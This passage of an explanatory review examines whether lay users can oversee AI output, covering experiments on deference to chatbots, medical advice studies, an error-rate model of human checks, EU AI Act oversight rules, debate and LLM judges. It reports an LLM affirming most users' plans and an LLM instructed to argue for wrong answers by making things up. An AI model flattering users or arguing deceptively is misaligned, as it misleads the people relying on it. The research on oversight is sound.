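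Participants also had good reason to expect a working tool. Someone who expects ChatGPT to solve 90% of such puzzles, and expects to solve only half of them alone, is more likely to be right by following its answer unless they can see a mistake in it. Even the sabotaged chatbot in Study 1 helped overall. Across right and wrong advice, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 45.8% for people without it. If participants had responded the same way regardless of the chatbot's accuracy, any chatbot that was right more than 36% of the time would have helped them.

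Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to AI can be rational. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) makes the same point about well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people. In it, Nave says a good AI system helps when it is right and does no harm when it is wrong. The chatbot failed by that standard, but so would any advisor whose mistakes people can't recognise.

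Still, the idea of minimal scrutiny has some merit. Participants could have checked the answers with a little arithmetic, which is far easier than checking a diagnosis. With pay and feedback, they rejected wrong advice about twice as often, so many of them must have been able to catch more mistakes than they normally did. Part of that improvement may have come from learning that the chatbot was unreliable, since the feedback showed its errors as well as their own.

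The three studies replicate one another, but they all come from the same team and use the same kind of puzzle. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect. People became less willing to admit ignorance after seeing AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they stood to gain from accuracy. That study used questions the AI almost always got wrong, so its participants also had a much worse tool than they had reason to expect. By contrast, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice if the AI justified it badly. That result is hard to reconcile with a general habit of accepting whatever an AI says. People may scrutinise reasons more when they have views of their own, as most do on moral questions, than on puzzles where they expect the AI to do better.

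### Medical scenarios

Unlike the puzzle experiments, in which the researchers planted the errors, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied what people got from unaltered models. Three doctors first wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

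The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine being the patient, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

| Measure (%) | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
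|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a user | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| User named one in the final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Model alone chose the best action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| User chose the best action | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

People who used an LLM chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on medical questions, the group without AI was the most accurate.

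Users often didn't give the models all the relevant information. When the researchers gave a model the full scenario, it named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, compared with about 69% in conversations with users. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important details, and users supplied more of them later in only seven of those. The patient with the cough could make the same mistake by not mentioning a recent cold. A doctor would probably ask about it, because doctors learn to draw out details that patients don't know are important.

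The models also contributed to the loss. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 69% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers included one. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and users listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. If users had picked at random from the models' suggestions, about 34% of their choices would have been correct, so their own judgement added very little. One user explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A few users did better, including one who seems to have held back some symptoms to test the model's suggestions against them later.

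Participants were acting out a written case for a small payment, and someone with real symptoms might take more care. The data date from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. A newer model could recover some of the missing details by asking more questions. It could also offer one well-supported diagnosis instead of a list, although users would then have less to compare if that diagnosis was wrong. Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether better models will improve users' results. Standard tests offer little guidance. When the researchers replaced the human users with LLMs playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

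### Whether preference becomes action

The Oxford participants often failed to use good advice, so it is unclear how much people act on advice from an LLM they say they trust. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, which had 572 participants including the human advisors, people decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They rated the LLM (ChatGPT-5.5) as more trustworthy than the human advisors by 0.92 standard deviations, which means a random rating of the LLM would be higher than a random rating of a human advisor 74% of the time. The LLM affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors.

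Yet average donations were £25.80 after advice from the LLM, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance. The LLM and the human advisors gave similar advice, which helps to explain this. When the LLM suggested an amount, it averaged £36.70, and the human advisors' suggestions averaged £35.90. People given similar advice will tend to make similar decisions, even if they rate the advisors differently.

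When the researchers asked the LLM for its own decision outside a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. In conversations with people, it suggested giving far less, apparently because its suggestions shifted toward their views. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would resist an LLM that pressed them to do something they hadn't planned.

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. A representative sample of 2,302 UK residents talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the advice, as did 59.5% of a control group who had only chatted about their hobbies. People reported following high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes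 advice, and 62% of those who rated their problem as very severe reported following it.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Maier and colleagues compared the decisions of people who received advice with those of people who had no advisor, so they could detect only changes that the advice caused. Luettgau and colleagues asked people whether they had followed the advice, and someone can truthfully answer yes after doing what they already intended to do. If an LLM affirms most people's plans, as it did in the donation experiment, many people may report following its advice even though it had little influence on them.

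The 75.6% figure is also self-reported, and it is weak evidence of whether people catch errors, because the advice was rarely bad. Only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful, and the researchers' software blocked them before anyone saw them. People did not become more selective as the stakes rose, which is more worrying, although this is only a correlation and another AI model rated the stakes. A few weeks later, the people who followed the advice had about the same well-being as the control group.

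As in the donation experiment, the forecasters in Himmelstein and Budescu's study were no more persuaded by the kind of advisor they preferred than by the other kind. If preferences affect decisions so little, people who say they distrust chatbots may still accept a chatbot's wrong answer.

### How often people check

Users who can't recognise a wrong answer might still catch it by checking another source. In a survey by Yun and Bickmore, published in March 2025, 12 of 63 chatbot users had cross-checked health information and 30 had followed it. With a sample this small, the true share who cross-check could plausibly be from 11% to 30%, and the share who follow the advice from 36% to 60%. The habits of today's much larger group of users may also differ.

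People in the survey seldom used AI to check other sources either. Of the 214 who answered a question about verifying information from search engines and health websites, five had consulted an AI tool. When asked how they validated online information, 40 of 132 people chose asking a health professional, the most common answer. That is probably the best check available to the patient with the cough, but it takes an appointment, and people often turn to a chatbot to avoid one.

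People check answers more in experiments that give them time and internet access, such as Yazan and colleagues' test of a warm chatbot. But participants know they are in a study, and may check more than they would at home.

### Pay and feedback

Study 3 by Shaw and Nave shows that people catch more errors when they have a reason to try and are told how they did. The accuracy results are less encouraging than the rejection rates. As a baseline, each participant also solved one puzzle without the chatbot.

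| Condition | Right without chatbot (%) | Right with right advice (%) | Right with wrong advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 18.7 points from their baseline without the chatbot, compared with 11.7 points for people without pay or feedback. The difference between these losses could be due to chance, because the baseline comes from one puzzle per person, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm. People with pay and feedback rejected wrong advice more often, but they would also have solved more puzzles alone, so they had more right answers to lose. They scored 63.3% over all the puzzles where the chatbot was available, about the same as without it. People without pay or feedback scored 49.6% with the chatbot,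 about 7 points above their baseline.

Because the same people got both pay and feedback, the study can't separate their effects. Experiments by Jones and colleagues isolate the effect of feedback. Psychology students first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an LLM instructed to argue for a particular answer, even if it had to make things up. In the first four conversations, the LLM always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student's original answer.

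| Experiment and final question | Persuaded after four right answers (%) | Persuaded after four wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback, student unsure | 95 | 61 |
| 2: no feedback, student unsure | 90 | 89 |
| 3: feedback, student sure and right | 67 | 21 |
| 3: no feedback, student sure and right | 38 | 48 |

Without feedback, students trusted an LLM that had been wrong four times in a row as much as one that had been right four times. In Experiment 2 they rated the consistently wrong LLM as making more errors (4.0 out of 7, compared with 3.0), but this didn't change their behavior. With feedback they became more careful, though 61% of the unsure students still adopted the answer of an LLM that had just been wrong four times.

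Feedback also has a drawback that matters more for a good system than for a bad one. When people learn that a system is reliable, they trust it more and are less likely to catch its occasional errors. In the final conversation of Experiment 3, the LLM argued for a wrong answer against students who were right and, on average, 95% confident. When the LLM had already given four right answers, it persuaded 67% of the students who had received feedback and 38% of those who had not. Students learned from feedback how much to trust the LLM overall, which is different from spotting the particular answer that was wrong.

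Students could sometimes recognize a bad argument if they knew the subject. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, on questions they felt sure about and without feedback, the LLM changed their minds 81% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. True answers had no such advantage when the LLM stated them without arguing, so the conversation seems to have exposed some bad arguments. But on the questions students were least sure about, which are the ones people would normally want a chatbot's help with, true arguments were no more persuasive than false ones in Experiments 1 and 2.

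Outside experiments, people also rarely get prompt and clear feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that people may wait a long time to learn whether financial or dietary advice was good, and that many other things affect the outcome.

### Answering before the AI does

A simpler approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call steps like this cognitive forcing functions because they make people think before accepting a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) reported that such steps can reduce over-reliance on AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which reviews how people respond to AI errors, includes a study that paired such steps with incorrect suggestions about nutrition. The study measured how often people disagreed with the AI and how accurate their decisions were.

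Answering a question independently before seeing the AI's answer helps because any disagreement shows which answers to check. This works better the more accurate the person is. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a lay person is right on 60, with unrelated errors. The lay person has to check the 42 answers on which they disagree to find six AI errors, and misses another four because both are wrong. Someone who is right on 90 questions will disagree with the AI on only 18, and nine of those will be AI errors. The lay person would do worse by keeping their own answers than by always deferring to the AI, so answering first is useful only if they can then check the disputed answers against something more reliable.

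All the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments chose an answer and rated their confidence before the LLM responded, yet many still gave up right answers. The LLM persuaded students less often when they were more confident at the start. Answering first therefore doesn't reliably protect people from an LLM that argues back, but these experiments can't show how much it helped because no group heard from the LLM before answering.

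Committing to an answer first could also make people too slow to accept good advice. In the judge-advisor experiments, where everyone gives an estimate before seeing the advice, people usually moved toward the advice less than they should have. If an AI is right far more often than its user, committing first could cause more harm than it prevents.

Many tasks don't have a short answer that a person could write down first, so researchers have tried other prompts for them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had people judge whether an AI's plan for a task was ready to use, then examine its assumptions or consider what-if questions, and judge it again. Changing one's mind after such a prompt is a sign of reflection, but it improves oversight only if people change their minds more about bad plans than good ones.

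Shaw recommends that people who want to protect their skills form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge it (quoted in Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*). Shaw's experiments did not test this. The advice also works only if the AI's answer is independent of the person's, so the patient with the cough would have to tell the chatbot about the symptoms and the recent cold without mentioning any suspicion about the pill.

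## Whether non-expert users can serve as a layer of oversight

Companies that offer chatbots commonly leave it to users to check the output. OpenAI, for instance, has long used a line under ChatGPT's text box to warn people that ChatGPT can make mistakes and ask them to check important information. A benefits office does something similar when it has a clerk approve AI-drafted replies. In both cases a lay person serves as a layer of oversight, one of several checks that an output passes through before it has effects. The layer is worth having if it leads to fewer mistakes than following the AI unchecked.

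A notice may have as little effect as the cue Liao and Sundar tested. It also appears beside every answer, right or wrong, so it can't help the patient with the cough decide which answers to check.

### Three positions on user oversight

The argument for relying on users is that they know their own case and have to live with the result. Suppose the chatbot blames the pill for a cough, but the patient once took it for years without coughing. The patient can see that the answer missed something without knowing any pharmacology, and nobody at the company that runs the chatbot could have noticed. Governments keep people involved in algorithmic decisions for a similar reason. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, explains that judges, teachers and social workers need discretion because people's circumstances differ, while an algorithm follows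 fixed rules and can't adapt to an unusual case.

Knowing one's own case helps with only some errors, though. If the chatbot confuses two types of blood-pressure pill, only one of which often causes a cough, nothing in the patient's history will reveal the mistake. People also don't always know which facts about themselves matter, which is probably one reason Bean and colleagues' participants told the models too little.

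Unlike the clerk, the patient has to live with the result and so has a motive to check the advice. That motive may not be enough, since people in Luettgau and colleagues' study reported following high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. Another reason to leave the decision with patients is that they are entitled to refuse a pill even if the chatbot and the doctor are both right about it.

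Green argues the opposite, that a human check often gives false assurance. The article surveys 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a restriction an agency can get around by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Others leave the final decision to an official's discretion. The strictest call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

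According to Green, most of the evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies require. Police in London overseeing a live facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. US judges have made the opposite mistake. They frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green also cites a more encouraging case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

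Requiring human checks that don't work can do harm, because officials may then adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected. Green's main example is a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence in the case because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score can only improve sentences by changing some of them, so it has no use if it may only support decisions judges would have made anyway. If officials trust an algorithm only when people frequently override it, they should improve it or stop using it.

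A nominal check also shifts blame to the person doing the checking. When an algorithm causes harm, the agency can blame the employee who approved the output, although that employee had little say over how the system worked. Similarly, a notice telling users to verify answers could make a chatbot's mistake look like the user's carelessness.

Green's evidence comes mainly from officials who make decisions about other people, often using a risk score that they can't question. The patient is deciding about their own health and can ask the chatbot to explain its answers. Even so, the experiments with chatbots in the previous section found much the same failures. Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human check works, and get public approval before using it. This is hard to apply to the patient, because no agency reviews their private conversations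 with a chatbot.

Many researchers who study these failures hold a third position, that lay people can check well if someone designs the task for them. Their proposals include the feedback, verification buttons and answer-first steps described in earlier sections. Green would also accept a human check that was supported by evidence. The two sides disagree about how often such evidence will turn up, which depends on quantities that researchers can measure.

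### When a check lowers the error rate

Suppose an AI system gives wrong answers at a rate of e. The user rejects a share w of the wrong answers and a share r of the right ones, and whatever replaces a rejected answer is right with probability a. The user removes an error by rejecting a wrong answer and finding a right one, and adds an error by rejecting a right answer and replacing it with a wrong one. The check therefore lowers the number of errors only if

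e·w·a > (1 − e)·r·(1 − a)

and the error rate after the check is

e − e·w·a + (1 − e)·r·(1 − a)

The table shows what would happen to 1,000 answers from an AI that is wrong 10% of the time if a user rejected 20% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. In one case, users work out their own replacements and get 46% of them right. In the other, an expert who is right 95% of the time supplies the replacements.

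| What replaces a rejected answer | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |
| User's own answer | 9.2 | 48.6 | 139.4 | 13.9 |
| Expert's answer | 19.0 | 4.5 | 85.5 | 8.6 |
| Expert's answer half the time, otherwise the AI's | 9.5 | 2.3 | 92.8 | 9.3 |

The user in the second row is twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one but still lowers overall accuracy. Right answers outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so the user rejects 90 right answers and only 20 wrong ones. More than half of the answers the user replaces them with are wrong.

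The values of w, r and a are illustrative, loosely based on the rejection rates and unaided accuracy in Shaw and Nave's first study. Using that study's exact figure for r, 7.3%, would give an error rate of 12.6%, so the rounding doesn't cause the harm. The bigger uncertainty is whether the rejection rates would hold for a more accurate chatbot. The one in that study was wrong about half the time, and people might reject fewer answers, both right and wrong, from a chatbot that is wrong only one time in ten.

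A single value for a is also a simplification. Across the three studies, people who overrode wrong advice found the right answer about 73% of the time, so those who notice an error may be better than average at correcting it. If a is 73% for the wrong answers and stays at 46% for the right ones, the error rate is 13.4%. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pill is causing the cough, rejecting an answer means choosing its opposite, so every rejected wrong answer becomes right and every rejected right answer becomes wrong. The same user would then remove 20 errors and add 90, for an error rate of 17%.

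With the original values of w, r and a, the user's own answers start to help only when the AI is wrong more than about 37% of the time. A person who is a useful check on a poor system can therefore do harm as the system improves, even if they check just as carefully. This also counts against a rule, which Green found in some policy guidance, that treats a decision as automated if the human reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. Reviewers of a good system should nearly always agree with it, and those who disagree more often to satisfy the rule will mostly reject correct answers.

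Dividing the inequality through shows how discerning a user has to be:

w / r > [(1 − e) / e] × [(1 − a) / a]

If an AI is wrong 10% of the time and users' own answers are right 46% of the time, users must reject wrong answers 10.6 times as often as right ones to reduce errors. In Shaw and Nave's studies, people who got pay and feedback had the highest ratio of any group, at 5.4. They were also better at the puzzles, solving 64.2% without the chatbot, which lowers the required ratio to 5.0. If they behaved the same way with an AI that had a 10% error rate, they would reduce that rate to 9.8%. Even with a well-designed task, a lay check might be only barely worthwhile if users have to supply the replacement answers themselves.

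Referring rejected answers to an expert changes the error rate more than making users somewhat more discerning does. The user in the table sends the expert 110 answers out of 1,000, which reduces the number of errors by 14.5. Sending 110 answers chosen at random would reduce it by only 5.5, so the user's judgment has some value, though it is weak. But 80 of the 100 errors never reach the expert. If users also give up on half of the referrals and go back to the AI's answer, more than half of the wrong answers they had caught stay wrong, and the error rate falls only to 9.3%.

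Referrals to an expert add more errors than they remove if the AI is already accurate enough. At these values, where the expert is wrong 5% of the time, this happens once the AI is wrong less than about 2.6% of the time.

All of this counts every error equally, but some errors do more harm than others. The user who supplies the replacements adds about 5.3 errors for each one removed, so the check would still be worthwhile if the AI's errors were more than 5.3 times as harmful as the user's. That is plausible when the AI sometimes recommends something dangerous and rejecting its advice only means waiting. It is less plausible for the patient with the cough, because ignoring a correct answer about the pill could also do harm.

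### What EU law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who is eligible for public benefits. *Article 14* requires providers, the organisations that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

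The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor how the system operates and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that already uses AI to assess claims could therefore have until 2030. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one standard for high-risk systems,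 on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act*, European Parliament Research's guide to the timetable.

Requiring awareness of automation bias is a weak way to catch errors. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and why the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides how much time a clerk has for each case.

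The duty to choose competent overseers is more promising, because competence can raise both w and a. But the Act doesn't require anyone to measure how many wrong answers overseers catch or how many right ones they reject. A deployer could train its clerks and let them override the system, and still end up with more errors than before. The 2026 regulation also weakened a related duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

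These rules don't cover the patient, because the duties of deployers don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The exemption makes sense, since no law could reasonably require patients to be competent in pharmacology. But it means that nobody has to train or support the most common kind of lay overseer.

### Why several checks can miss the same error

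A natural response to a weak check is to add more checks. Article 14 of the EU AI Act does this for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities.

Adding reviewers helps less when they miss the same errors. Suppose each reviewer misses 80% of wrong answers. If their misses are independent, three reviewers will all miss the same error 0.8³ ≈ 51% of the time. But suppose half of the errors are so convincing that everyone misses them, and each reviewer independently misses 60% of the rest, which are easier to spot. Each reviewer still misses 80% overall, but the three together miss 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6³ ≈ 61%. With ten reviewers, the share of errors missed would fall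 to 11% in the first case but only to 50% in the second.

Fluent errors are likely to be convincing. An error that persuades one lay person will probably persuade the next, because both see the same confident tone, detailed explanation and link to a real website. Facial recognition has a similar problem. The system picks out faces that resemble the suspect's, so two officers who compare the same pair of photographs may both mistake the resemblance for a match.

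Reviewers also influence one another. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) summarises earlier research on groups of people, which found that combining judgements helps when errors are independent, but that seeing other people's answers can make errors more alike. A supervisor who sees that a clerk has approved a reply may read it less critically, and the clerk may have approved it expecting the supervisor to catch any problems.

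The people who rate a model's answers during training are an earlier layer of oversight, and they can miss the same errors that users miss. Training a model on lay people's approval can raise approval without raising accuracy.

Extra reviewers also reject more correct answers. If three reviewers each independently reject 10% of correct answers, and any one of them can block an answer, they block 27%. An organisation gets more from reviewers who have different information. One clerk could decide a claim from the file without seeing the AI's draft, while another checks the draft against the rules. Similarly, a patient's doctor adds an independent check by examining the patient before reading what the chatbot wrote.

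### Help for lay judges

AI safety researchers have studied this problem because AI systems may come to know more than anyone who supervises them. Lay people working with today's models are already in that position. An experimenter can give them questions they can't answer alone, let them use some form of help, and score their judgements against answers from experts or from a text they haven't read.

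Bowman and colleagues (2022) report encouraging results from an early test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People who answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable LLM assistant did substantially better than either the model alone or people without help. Since they beat the model alone, their checks must have removed more errors than they added, unlike those of participants in the used-car experiment, for example. But the models of 2022 were much weaker than today's, so people had more errors to find, and an answer they rejected was less likely to be correct.

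In a debate, the judge also sees an opposing argument. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two LLMs argued for opposing answers to questions about a text that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after the debates, compared with 60% without them. LLM judges improved from 48% to 76%.

An opponent in a debate has a reason to point out the weakest step in an argument, which a lay reader might not find alone. A single LLM that argues for one answer may not help lay people, as Jones and colleagues found on the questions their students knew least about. An explanation from the system itself may not help either, since Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

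In more recent work, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that debate helps human judges but not the weaker models that researchers often use as cheap substitutes for them. If this difference holds generally, tests with weak AI judges will underestimate how much debate helps people. The finding also conflicts with the improvement that Khan and colleagues found for LLM judges, so the benefit for AI judges may depend on the models and the task.

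Debate would be harder to use for the patient's question. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, one of two answers was right, and it could be identified from the text. The patient could ask one chatbot to argue that the pill is causing the cough and another to argue that the cold is, but the true cause might be something else, such as asthma. Both chatbots might also invent evidence. Their arguments would be more useful if each chatbot had to quote the pill's information leaflet, which the patient can check, and if the patient then took any remaining disagreement to the doctor.

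### Replacing lay judges with LLMs

An LLM could also judge another system's answers in place of the lay person. It would have more pharmacological information than the patient, and its judgments wouldn't suffer from fatigue over a long queue of cases. It could therefore raise both w and a in the inequality. But an LLM trained on data similar to the other system's might accept that system's wrong answers, and it could have its own biases about which sources to trust.

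In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested for these biases by giving LLMs versions of experiments originally run on people. In mid-2024, they asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. Every model rated the human expert higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

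The same models then had to bet, as people did in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments. Each prompt listed ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the model had to bet $100 on one of them. The human was the better predictor in half of the prompts, so a model that always chose the better predictor would have bet on the algorithm half the time. Instead, the models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm in 53% of cases and the human in 35%, and made no clear choice in the rest. When both predictors were algorithms with neutral names, the models had no consistent preference, so the label probably caused the preference for the algorithm.

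These models stated more trust in human experts but bet on algorithms. A company that only asked an LLM judge whom it trusted would have wrongly expected it to favour human experts. The larger models were much better at choosing the stronger predictor, but most of them also favoured the algorithm.

Newer models don't show this pattern. In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments with versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4. Average trust ratings were close to neutral, and all of the models rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance would predict. The preference for betting on the algorithm was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The models had also become far better at the task. The researchers estimated from a regression that the smaller 2024 models picked the better predictor about 31% of the time when it was human, and that their 2026 counterparts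 did so about 93% of the time. A bias measured in one generation of models therefore doesn't reliably predict bias in the next, and even the models in the second test are no longer the latest.

Bajaj and Tiganj found a bias in the other direction when models saw a source's label but not its track record. They gave four LLMs yes-or-no questions, along with answers that supposedly came from friends, human experts or other LLMs. The answers were right half the time, whatever the label. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine supposed sources all gave that answer.

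| Task | Nine human experts wrong (%) | Nine other LLMs wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5 | 16.0 |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0 | 15.5 |
| Moral judgement | 63.9 | 38.7 |

The models got 10–12% of the reading questions wrong even without seeing anyone else's answer, so the labels don't explain all of these mistakes. But the label alone accounts for the gap between the columns. When one expert and one LLM disagreed, the models seldom changed their original answer, but when they did, they sided with the expert 81–95% of the time.

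An LLM that serves as one of several layers of oversight may pass an error it would otherwise have caught if it sees that a human expert has approved the draft. Its approval then adds little to the expert's. An organisation can reduce this problem by hiding who wrote or approved each answer, which is easier to hide from an LLM than from a clerk who knows the people in the office.

Hiding the source doesn't help with an error that is convincing in itself. Neither pair of experiments tested whether LLMs catch fluent mistakes in another model's prose, which a replacement for lay judges would have to do. An organisation could test LLM judges with planted errors, as it could human reviewers. It would need to repeat the test with each new model and check whether the LLM misses the same errors as the human reviewers.
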